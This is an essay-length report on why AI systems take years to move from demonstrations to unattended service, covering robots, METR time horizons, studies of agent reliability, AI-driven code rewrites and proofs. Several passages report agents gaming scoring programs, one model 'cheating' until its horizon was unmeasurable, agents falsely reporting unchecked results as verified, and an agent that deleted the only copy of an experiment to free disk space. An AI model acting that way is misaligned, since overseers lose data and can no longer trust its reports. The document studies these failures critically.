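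A laundry-folding robot in a home has some of the advantages of a warehouse robot, because it can stay in one place while a person brings it the clothes. Weave's Isaac 1 costs $7,999, according to PYMNTS's *Weave’s $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026). Few people would pay that for folding alone, so makers keep adding chores. The maker of Taku says its robot can load washers, fold towels, chop vegetables and stock shelves, according to ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026). Each new chore gives customers another reason to buy a robot, but it also adds new objects to handle and new ways to fail.

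### Humanoids at work and the forecasts for them

The best-documented humanoid deployments are closer to warehouse work than to housework. In November 2025 the American company Figure reported that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours at a BMW factory in South Carolina. The same month, Agility Robotics said its Digit robots had moved more than 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia. Both are real jobs, but each consists of moving one kind of object between known places.

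Home humanoids have relied more openly on remote operators. When 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 Neo in October 2025, it said that its staff could operate the robot remotely for chores it hadn't learned. In a demonstration of household tasks for a reporter, an operator controlled Neo the entire time. Unlike the remote assistants who advise driverless cars, these operators move the robot themselves. Few makers publish how often operators take control, so Sunday's figure for Memo, despite its limits, is more informative than what most makers disclose.

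| Forecast | What happened | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elon Musk, August 2021: Tesla will have a humanoid prototype in 2022 | Tesla showed a walking prototype in September 2022 | Right |
| Musk, April 2024: Tesla may sell its Optimus robot to others by the end of 2025 | Musk said in January 2026 that Optimus was still in research and development | Wrong |
| Musk, July 2024: useful robots will be working inside Tesla in 2025 | Musk said in January 2026 that its factories were not using them in any material way | Wrong |
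| 1X, March 2025: trials in a few hundred to a few thousand homes by the end of 2025 | In August 2026, 1X still expected to begin customer deliveries later that year | Probably wrong |
| Sunday, by August 2026: a trial in homes that autumn | Memo worked in 20 homes | Right |

The correct forecasts were for a prototype and a small trial. As with driverless cars, companies did much worse at forecasting useful work on a large scale. Sunday also had a much easier task than Musk because it was forecasting only a few months ahead.

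### Brooks on dexterity

Rodney Brooks, whose forecasts about driverless cars had a mixed record, has been more consistently right about robot hands. In January 2018 he predicted that dexterous robot hands would not be generally available before 2030. He also predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could get around almost any American home, including its stairs and clutter, before 2026, and that no affordable product would do so before 2035. Memo's trial doesn't contradict either forecast, because a wheeled robot can fold clothes without climbing stairs or having humanlike hands.

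In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks (2025) argued that companies were collecting the wrong data. Many train robots on videos of people's hands or recordings of remote operators, which capture little of what a hand feels. Speech and image recognition succeeded with data from good microphones and cameras, but nobody has an equally good way to record touch. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) accordingly adds a prediction that robots in actual use will remain far less dexterous than human hands beyond 2036.

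The evidence since then supports the comparison with human hands but weakens the idea that robots need good touch sensing to be useful. Robots now fold mixed laundry and make espresso with simple grippers, guided mainly by cameras. Some household jobs may not need the touch sensing that Brooks considers missing, just as the 2015 winner didn't need to plan a grasp because it used suction. Jobs such as buttoning a child's coat are a better test of his argument, because the fingers block much of the cameras' view.

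Brooks has since retired his tables of dated predictions from 2018. He explains in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that the remaining dates were getting sparse and that many things had "gone in different directions than where everyone believed" they would. He will continue the yearly review and score his newer predictions, which give directions more than dates.

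## AI agents that work on computers

An AI agent that works on a computer has some big advantages over a robot. It can usually restore a file it has damaged, and its makers can run thousands of copies at once. But the agents of early 2025, like the robots, did the parts of a job better than the whole. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced time horizons, observed that agents often struggled more with carrying out many actions in a row than with the skill or knowledge each action required. Agents have since improved so fast at long tasks that METR has had trouble measuring them.

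### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, starts with tasks that a program can score. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, introduced in January 2026, has 228 of them, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. A short task might be looking up a fact or writing one function, while a task of several hours might be debugging a complicated system in which each fix reveals a new problem. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems would not count as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel.

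METR then measures how long each task takes a person by paying professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do it as fast as they can. Each task typically gets about four attempts, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR lacked enough valid times and used an expert's value instead. Because the people it hires don't know the project beforehand, a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours, and someone who knows the code might need much less time.

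Next, METR runs the agent six times on every task. Reviewers look for runs that passed by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work, and change those scores. Finally, METR fits its log-logistic curve to the agent's results and reads off the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

METR first estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of finishing a task 2 hours 17 minutes long and an 80% chance of finishing one 25 minutes long, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. On a curve through those two points, the agent's odds of success fall by about 43% each time the task doubles in length, so it would have about a 36% chance of finishing a task of four and a half hours.

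None of these numbers measures how long an agent works. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From minutes to a working week

| Agent | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March version) | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
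| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week | Not given |

The first four rows are METR's January 2026 estimates, which predate a correction it made in March. The Opus 4.6 figure comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and the Mythos Preview figure from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats the working-week figure from The Information, along with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

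In January, METR calculated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Growth has therefore been faster in recent years, though how much faster depends on the starting date. METR found very similar trends at 50% and 80% success rates.

The measurements became less certain as the agents became too capable for the tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert. An agent with even odds on each of five tasks has a 19% chance of passing at least four, so a high score on so few tasks could easily be luck. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours on this set are unreliable. It had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports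 that the November version adds tasks estimated to take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones.

Using a different set of tasks can change an agent's estimated horizon a lot. When METR moved to the larger set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how errors in the human times would affect the results. If those times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another, every horizon could be 2.3 times too high or too low, so a 12-hour horizon might really be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which makes the trend more trustworthy than any single horizon.

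The same proportional increase in horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

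Some agents also make the scores untrustworthy, because a scoring program can check their work only if they don't find ways around it. In June 2026, METR said it could not produce a robust horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a case Metavert discusses under the heading of cheating.

### Tasks an agent always passes or always fails

On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third in all six runs, failed about a third in all six, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance of success on every task of that length. If GPT-5 had had an even chance on every attempt, all six runs would have agreed on only one task in 32.

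The horizon therefore partly measures which tasks an agent can do at all, which affects how much retrying can help. Suppose an agent gets three attempts at each task, and a perfect checker identifies any success. If every attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, the agent would complete 87.5% of the tasks. If it instead always passes a third of the tasks, always fails another third and has a 50% chance per attempt on the rest, it would complete 62.5%, and more attempts could never raise that above two-thirds.

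A task's length also only roughly predicts whether an agent will fail it. A commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5 passed about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours but about half of those lasting four to 16 hours. The longer tasks probably happened to suit it better. An agent's average success rate on four-hour tasks is therefore weak evidence about whether it can do a particular four-hour job unattended.

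When a horizon doubles, the agent may have become more reliable at tasks it already passed sometimes, or it may have gained a new ability, which is like adding a missing component. A curve of averages does not show which kind of progress occurred.

### More capable, but only slightly more reliable

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tried to measure how dependably agents behave, separately from how often they succeed. They tested 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025 on two benchmarks, and the version of the study published at the ICML conference covers 15. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistant work such as browsing the web and working with files. In the other benchmark, τ-bench, the agent handles refunds, bookings and cancellations for simulated customers. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because earlier work had found errors in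 the other 24.

| Property | How the researchers tested it | What they found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Ran every task five times | Low for all models, which chose similar actions but in varying order |
| Robustness | Reworded requests, changed data formats and made tools fail 20% of the time | Most models coped with faults and new formats, but many were sensitive to wording |
| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was after each task | Confidence became more realistic, but on GAIA it mostly became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones |
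| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules | The newest models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the commonest violation |

Accuracy rose steadily over the 18 months of releases. The average of the first three properties rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The researchers left safety out of the average because averaging could hide a rare disaster.

These consistency scores can fall when an agent improves. An agent that fails a task in all five runs is perfectly consistent, while a successor that passes three of the five is more useful but less consistent. With five runs per task, the preprint's formula in effect counts the tasks on which all five results match, so passing four runs scores no better than passing two. This measure can therefore grow slowly while success rates rise quickly.

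The results still matter for unattended work, because customers will phrase requests in ways that no fixed set of tests covers. An agent that handles "I want to cancel my subscription" but not "please end my plan" will fail some of those customers. A company also can't assume that an agent's success rate on one set of instructions will hold when the wording changes.

### Passing the tests and finishing the work

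A program can test whether code works much more easily than whether anyone would want to keep it. METR compared the two judgements in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025) by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of tasks, but none of it was ready to use. Even when the main function worked, the code had problems with test coverage, formatting or general quality.

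METR later asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 changes written by AI. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that they would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the automatic tests. That estimate accounts for maintainers also rejecting some changes written by people. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human programmers in normal practice, could not respond to the reviewers' comments. The rejected code may often have needed only another revision, but someone had to notice the problems first.

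Newer benchmarks are designed to include this judgement in the score. In October 2026, the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, which grades changes on whether a maintainer would accept them. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest in its comparison. The leading agents can now meet a demanding standard on many tasks, but a project that accepted all their changes without review would still end up with a lot of bad code.

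The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests agents beyond programming, on 240 projects from freelance work such as animation, architecture and game design. People judge whether a client would accept the result. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects, but that score is too old to describe today's agents. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives more recent results. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities, on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees.

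METR's November update supports the same conclusion. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems by rewarding solutions that pass a test, but they have no comparable test for a good research idea.

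*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. At 80% success, the horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, which relies on a separate index of capabilities. Still, a gap this large is a reason to doubt that a benchmark horizon shows how long a job an agent can do at work.

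### How long runs go wrong

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks involving websites, an operating system, databases and a simulated robot by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. They collected more than 3,100 runs from versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4. Success did not fall fastest over the first few steps and then level off, as it would if each step had the same small chance of failure.

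Success usually held up for the first few extensions and then dropped sharply. The drop came very early on websites and much later on the operating system and databases. The agents must therefore have been making more errors per step as the tasks grew, or failing in ways that short tasks did not reveal. Planning errors and forgotten instructions made up a larger share of the failures on long tasks. In one example, an agent told to buy a new product filtered the results correctly, but after a lot of browsing it put a refurbished one in the basket, even though the instruction was still in its context.

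A language model classified these failures, and the researchers compared its labels with a person's on only 40 runs, where the two agreed well. The models in the experiment are now old, so the task lengths at which they broke down are a poor guide to current agents. The shape of the curve is still a warning for forecasters, because an agent that does well on five-step tasks and nearly as well on ten-step tasks may fail most 15-step tasks.

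Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, examined where 2,518 agent runs first went wrong. The runs covered software engineering, scientific data analysis and computer use (here, tasks in a text terminal). Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake only if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time.

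After its first mistake, the agent failed to solve the task in 69.5% of runs. In 38.5% of runs, it never noticed the mistake, based on language models' classification of its later reasoning. When the agent did notice, the reason was usually an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, it caught the mistake only about one time in seven.

| | Software engineering | Computer use |
| --- | --- | --- |
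| Chance of an error after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Chance of an error after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Tasks solved despite a first mistake | 72% | 19% |

The last row shows the most important difference between the two kinds of work. Coding agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes, but failing tests and error messages often led them to a working solution anyway. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but still couldn't fix it.

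The table's figures give a rough sense of how much this recovery matters. The software runs averaged 28 steps. At 97% accuracy per step, about 43% of runs (0.97^28) would contain no mistake if mistakes were spread evenly. Recovering in 72% of the rest would raise the coding agents' overall success rate to 84%. With the computer-use agents' recovery rate, it would be only 54%. Real mistakes cluster in difficult runs, so these aren't estimates of actual success rates. But they show why per-step accuracy is a poor basis for a forecast unless you also know how often the agent recovers from mistakes.

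Most of the failures were also hard to detect from the end of the run, because the last step looked correct in 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs. An agent can start from a false assumption, carry out every later step competently and report that it has finished. In about 43% of failed runs, the researchers found no single decisive mistake because problems built up gradually, so catching the first error would not prevent every failure.

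Even a run that passes its test can do serious harm. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The scoring program still marked the task as solved. The researchers flagged 65 unsafe actions across the runs, and three-quarters of these actions were irreversible.

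Other models are not yet good at finding these mistakes. The best of six leading models identified the first mistake in 26.8% of the software runs and 32.3% of the computer-use runs. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, to find them, and it did better. When Scout chose among several attempts by the same agent, success on a set of terminal tasks rose from 81.8% to 90.2%, which removes almost half of the failures, or about a quarter of a nine. On software engineering tasks, success rose only from 75.6% to 78.0%.

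*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by systems in which several agents work together, to see whether the agents had the information they needed to catch their errors. The error typically occurred 18% of the way through a run, long before the failure became visible. In 72% of the runs, something had already contradicted the error, such as a search result or a message from another agent. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the contradiction. One agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

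An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs, but this rarely helped, and no response fully removed the error. The agents typically made a new plan based on the same false belief as the old one. Going back to a saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the plan or the instructions were wrong, so the agents would have repeated the error.

Claude did the annotation, and the researchers have not yet measured how well it agrees with human annotators on the researchers' own categories. In 59% of the runs with existing human labels for where the error started, Claude's label was within one step of the human one. An annotator that knows a run failed will find the contrary evidence more easily than an agent partway through the run. The sample contained only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents use such evidence successfully.

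Small mistakes can stop a capable agent, as in an example that the researchers take from another test. An agent that could use a chat program well had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It changed the name on its own chat account to Alex Turner, sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

### Two rewrites and a proof

In the summer of 2026, Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how AI agents had translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The Zig code was about 535,000 lines long, and one engineer supervised Claude as it did the work. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also owns Bun, so it had an interest in the result. Even so, few people would have expected agents to do this a year earlier.

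GitHub used agents to rebuild the software that runs its Copilot agent, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, this took about three and a half months and cost about $120,000 in AI use. One engineer drove most of the work, with a team in support, and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

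To keep up with the Bun rewrite, the supervising engineer would have had to read about 100 lines a minute for eight hours a day. Nobody can review code properly at that speed, so the engineer had to rely on automatic checks for most of it. Rewrites are unusually well suited to automatic checks because the old program already does what the new one should do. Programmers can run both on the same input and compare the results. They can also reuse tests that check only what the program does, since these don't depend on the language it is written in.

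The old program also helps with planning. It shows which functions the new one needs and how they fit together, so the agents have fewer chances to choose a bad overall strategy, the most common single mistake Rahman and colleagues found. Engineers can also divide the work into files or functions and test each one before starting the next. If an agent gets a function wrong ten times, the failed attempts waste some money, but it may still get the function right on the next try.

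This is partly why agents with a horizon of about a week on METR's tasks could contribute so much to a project that would have taken a team a year or more. They didn't have to complete it as one unbroken task, because engineers at both companies could decide what to do next and repair what the agents could not. The rewrites are very impressive, and they count as supervised products by the definitions used here. Tests still miss errors in situations nobody thought to test, so a rewritten program can pass them all and fail later on a rare input.

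The clearest success on a long task with no old program to copy came in mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds. OpenAI's agents proved that it can, under a smooth outside force. Live Science reports in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours. That equals about 100 years of continuous work by one agent.

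A proof checker confirmed the result. This program accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules, so a plausible ending can't hide a mistake in the middle of a long argument. Such mistakes were hidden this way in most of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied. People still have to check that the formal statement at the top is the theorem they wanted, but that statement is far shorter than the proof.

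With such a checker, agents can succeed even if most of their attempts fail. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 intermediate results and agents prove each one correctly in only 10% of attempts. The chance of getting all 1,000 right on the first try is practically zero, but the checker lets the agents keep each correct result and retry the others, so they will need about 10,000 attempts in total. Their success then depends on how many attempts they can make rather than on the product rule, and they can make many at once.

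This arithmetic works only if the agents have a strategy that can lead to a proof, and people disagree about where the strategy came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents had help with the strategy, which is often the first part of a long task to go wrong. What they did would still be enormous and difficult, but it would be weaker evidence that agents can do research from beginning to end.

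The proof also doesn't give a success rate, because OpenAI could choose the problem and needed only one correct proof, however many attempts failed. An agent that pays invoices can't discard its failed attempts, because the bank will carry out its wrong payments too.

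## What the cases share and where they differ

| | Machine translation | Speech | Driverless cars | Robots handling objects | AI agents on long tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First convincing demonstration | 1954 | 1976 | 2007 | 2010, folding towels | 2026, rewriting Bun |
| A forecast | Dostert, 1954: three to five years | Speech researchers, 1997: twelve uses, median date 2010 | Brin, 2012: public rides within five years | Musk, 2024: useful humanoids inside Tesla in 2025 | Cotra, 2026: a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year |
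| Unattended service in a limited domain | 1977, weather forecasts | By 1999, share prices | 2020, Phoenix suburbs | 2026, towels in a laundry | No clear case by late 2026 |
| Present scope | Most text, with human review in law and medicine | 40% of observed drive-through orders without help | Parts of 15 American metropolitan areas, off freeways | Single jobs in workplaces, trials in homes | Supervised software projects, proofs |
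| Cost of a failure | Small for gist, serious in medicine | A wrong burger | Injury or death | Small for cloth, higher for dishes | From wasted time to lost data or money |
| Checker | None reliable | The customer, if the machine reads the order back | None on the road | Cameras can catch a failed grasp | Good for code and proofs, poor for office work |
| Chance to retry | Yes, before anyone relies on the text | Yes, by asking again | Rarely | Usually, with cloth | Yes for code, no for payments |

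The spacecraft and weapons programmes are not in the table because people operate most of what they build.

In the four cases that led to a limited unattended service, the service began between 13 and 23 years after the demonstration. Driverless cars had the most dangerous failures but the shortest wait, so the danger of a failure can't by itself determine how long a system takes. The length of the wait depends heavily on which demonstration is chosen, though. Driverless taxis took 25 years rather than 13 if the count starts from the 1995 drive across the United States. Four cases are also too few to establish a typical wait, particularly since car companies had far more money and computing power than the people who built a translator for weather forecasts.

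### Five explanations for the delays

Compounding failure explains speech systems and AI agents best, because a ten-digit phone number or an order with five exchanges gives a system several chances to fail. It explains less about translation, because a reader can usually get the gist of a page despite one bad sentence. It doesn't explain the towel-folding robot of 2010, which folded every towel but was too slow. When Rui and colleagues chained robot skills together, the robot completed at most half as much of its 12-step plans as multiplying the skills' success rates would predict.

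Poor interfaces between the skills caused the extra failures in that experiment and much of the trouble at the Amazon picking contest. But they don't seem to be the main cause everywhere. If they were, end-to-end systems should have removed most of the delay, yet in speech translation they only matched the pipelines. Interfaces also can't easily explain why Waymo's cars do well on ordinary streets but badly at closed freeway lanes, since the same software connects the parts in both places.

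The long tail of rare cases does explain that difference, and also why a machine could translate weather forecasts decades before one could match professionals on general text. The makers of both services started early by choosing an operating domain that excluded most rare cases. However, towels in an industrial laundry present hardly any rare cases, and the unattended robot still took 16 years. Speed and price were probably bigger obstacles there.

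The difficulty of proving reliability seems to have delayed the first services less than RAND's calculation suggests. Waymo opened its Phoenix service before it had collected most of its statistical evidence. Google put translations on the web in 2006 without showing that they were correct, because most readers had little to lose from a mistake. For an office agent, reliability is easier to prove on routine invoices than on rare kinds of fraud.

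Losing the human fallback matters most when a product that is already popular has to start working unattended. Suppose a system fails once in 100 tasks and the person watching it catches 19 failures out of 20. Together they fail once in 2,000 tasks. If the person leaves, the system has to cut its failure rate to a twentieth to keep the results the same. This is why voice ordering could spread to hundreds of restaurants while it still needed help with most orders, and why taxi companies found it so hard to remove the safety driver. This doesn't apply to Google's web translations, which never had a human reviewer.

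The long tail of rare situations and the loss of the human fallback together explain the cases of driverless cars and home robots fairly well. Compounding errors matter more for coding agents, and good checkers have already reduced them.

### Regulation, cost and demand

Some delays have little to do with whether the system works. One can identify them by asking whether the system would have done the task alone if someone had waived the rules or covered the cost.

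Some translation may still need human work however good the machines become, because the American health-care rule and the European patent regulation both require it for certain texts. In California, the regulator decided the date of the freeway ban, but the underlying problem was technical. The state acted because Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes, and Waymo also stopped its freeway rides in places where the order didn't apply.

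Cost is harder to separate from technology. In 1962 the Georgetown group's translations cost more than human ones because people had to correct them, so the low quality caused the high price. The $16,000 Laundroid failed partly because of its price, but a machine that folded everything quickly might have found buyers.

Demand is the clearest example. Many speech researchers came to doubt that people would ever normally book flights by voice, partly because websites were easier, which perfect speech recognition would not have changed.

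### Time horizons in different domains

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared the speed of AI progress across several kinds of task. METR used AI models' published scores on nine existing benchmarks for which it could estimate how long the tasks take people, and ran almost no new experiments.

Where METR had scores for individual tasks, or for groups of easy, medium and hard tasks, it fitted its usual logistic curve. Where it had only an overall score, it assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as it does on METR's software tasks, then solved for the 50% horizon that would produce that score. On those software tasks, this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of the original estimates, and usually within 25%.

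METR used a different method for driving. It started with Tesla owners' reports of how far their cars go between *disengagements*, the moments when the car stops driving itself and a person takes over. It converted these distances into time by assuming speeds of 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. It then multiplied the average time by ln 2, or about 0.69, which gives the 50% horizon if the hazard rate is constant. For example, a car that averages an hour between disengagements has a horizon of about 42 minutes.

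In software, maths contests and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. For agents operating a computer through its screen or web pages, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. The horizon of Tesla's system took about 20 months to double. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

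The difference between these rates can change a forecast by years. A system that has to cut its failure rate to a twentieth, as in the example of the departing supervisor, needs about 4.3 doublings. That takes about 17 months if each doubling takes four months, and about seven years if each takes 20 months.

The Tesla figure is weak evidence about driverless cars in general, however. Owners may use the system only where they expect it to cope, and METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead but doesn't publish the necessary data. The other figures have problems too:

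- Benchmarks are easier than real work, and developers can train on them because they are cheap to score. Researchers may also build them in areas where they expect progress.
- Many had no measured human times. For one set of maths problems, the times came from Thomas Kwa, one of METR's researchers, who attempted 28 of them.
- Hardly any of the domains had short horizons, so the study can't show whether the areas where AI is weakest usually catch up.

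Task length also means little in some domains. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. A longer video doesn't necessarily require more steps, so errors have little chance to compound. In one test of computer use, more than 75% of sampled failures involved clicking in the wrong place, often after the agent had planned the right steps. One weak component can therefore keep an agent's horizon short, and fixing that component could abruptly lengthen it.

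Chess shows that a long horizon on one kind of task can transfer badly to others. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, cites a rough calculation by Tamay Besiroglu that chess programs of the early 1990s already had horizons of hours or days. Ho also rejects as absurd the idea that, because any job divides into seconds, a machine able to do every one-second task could do the whole economy's work. He objects that dividing the work creates a new problem of giving each piece the context it needs. Writing an email takes minutes, for example, but a good reply may depend on a conversation that nobody recorded.

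METR does not seem to have repeated the comparison. Its January 2026 update covered its software suite, and its main page on time horizons still refers readers to the 2025 study for other domains. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (November 2026) warns that METR's software results depend on conditions that software happens to meet, including specifications a program can check. It also still uses the 40-to-100-fold gap. If the old rates had held for the 16 months after July 2025, a horizon doubling every four months would have grown sixteenfold and Tesla's by about 74%.

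### Whether these cases are unusually late

People write histories of the forecasts that failed, so a collection of famous cases will probably exaggerate how late AI usually arrives compared with forecasts. Forecasts collected before the results were known provide a fairer test. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the median answers with what had happened and judged them, overall, "just right". Levermore (2023) scored the same survey and found that text generation and coding had progressed faster than the experts expected, while game playing and robotics had progressed more slowly.

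There is no sign of a general bias towards early dates. But the survey was about when each milestone would be feasible, which is closer to a demonstration than to an unattended service. Moore's surveys were mostly about everyday use, and the dates expected in them kept getting later for 12 years.

Forecasts of time horizons have recently been too cautious. Cotra extended the trend from 2019 to 2025 and got a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and GPT-6 Astra has since reached about a working week. The delays in the table are mostly in letting a system deal with the public or the physical world alone, so they give much less reason to expect slow progress on tasks that a program can score.

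### Go and protein structure

The board game Go has far too many possible positions for a computer to search them all. By 2009 a program could beat a leading professional on a small board. IEEE Spectrum (2014) took this as a sign that a computer "might yet become a Go champion". The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that Go programs were improving by about one amateur rank a year and, at that rate, might beat the world champion in about a decade.

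AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in a match announced in January 2016, and in March it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. According to Google Research's *AlphaGo*, experts had expected this to take at least another ten years. David Fotland, who had written a Go program, told Scientific American that the leap was "completely unexpected and unprecedented".

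In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage (2016) saw less reason for surprise. The earlier trend came from small teams with modest hardware, so he argued that forecasters should have expected faster progress once a large company put serious effort into the problem. On this view, AlphaGo was perhaps a few years early.

Go also has none of the features that delayed driverless cars. The rules determine who wins, losing a game does no harm, and a program can play itself millions of times. The board is the same in training and in matches. A list of human abilities would have helped a forecaster little, because professionals credit intuition for much of their play, and nobody knew how to build or test intuition separately.

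Protein structure prediction has an unusually good record of forecasts. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and biologists wanted to predict the shape from the sequence. Every two years, a contest called CASP tests predictions against structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. Its main score runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of the protein in the right place. A score of about 70 means the overall shape is accurate, and a score above 90 means the fine details are right too.

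DeepMind's first entry, AlphaFold, won in 2018 and improved on the previous contest's best result by about twice the usual amount. The computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, a competitor, wrote in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that if the trend continued, the overall shape might be solved in two more contests, or four years. He added that he saw no real reason to believe the trend would continue without new ideas. He privately expected the fine details to take until the late 2020s.

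In 2020 AlphaFold2 reached a median score of 92.4 and gave the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets. AlQuraishi wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that the speed of this progress had taken him completely by surprise. According to Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*, the best other teams scored about 75 on moderately difficult proteins, against about 90 for AlphaFold2. The other teams were therefore progressing roughly as AlQuraishi had expected, while AlphaFold2 was most of a decade ahead of his schedule.

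As one of its main changes, AlphaFold2 replaced a chain of separate stages with an end-to-end system, so its developers could tune every part for the accuracy of the final protein shape. In the older pipelines, a network might predict distances between atoms that could not all be true in three dimensions, and a later stage had to correct them. End-to-end training helped much more here than in speech translation, although AlQuraishi ranked it second to a better way of using related protein sequences.

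AlphaFold2 left some cases unsolved, such as proteins whose shape depends on other proteins attached to them. AlQuraishi thought some of these might take more work than the central problem had. But he considered them engineering problems, in which experts know what pieces they need, whereas before 2020 the central problem was scientific and might have taken a year or a century to solve. By this reasoning, a list of components can help forecast when an engineering problem will be solved, but not a scientific one.

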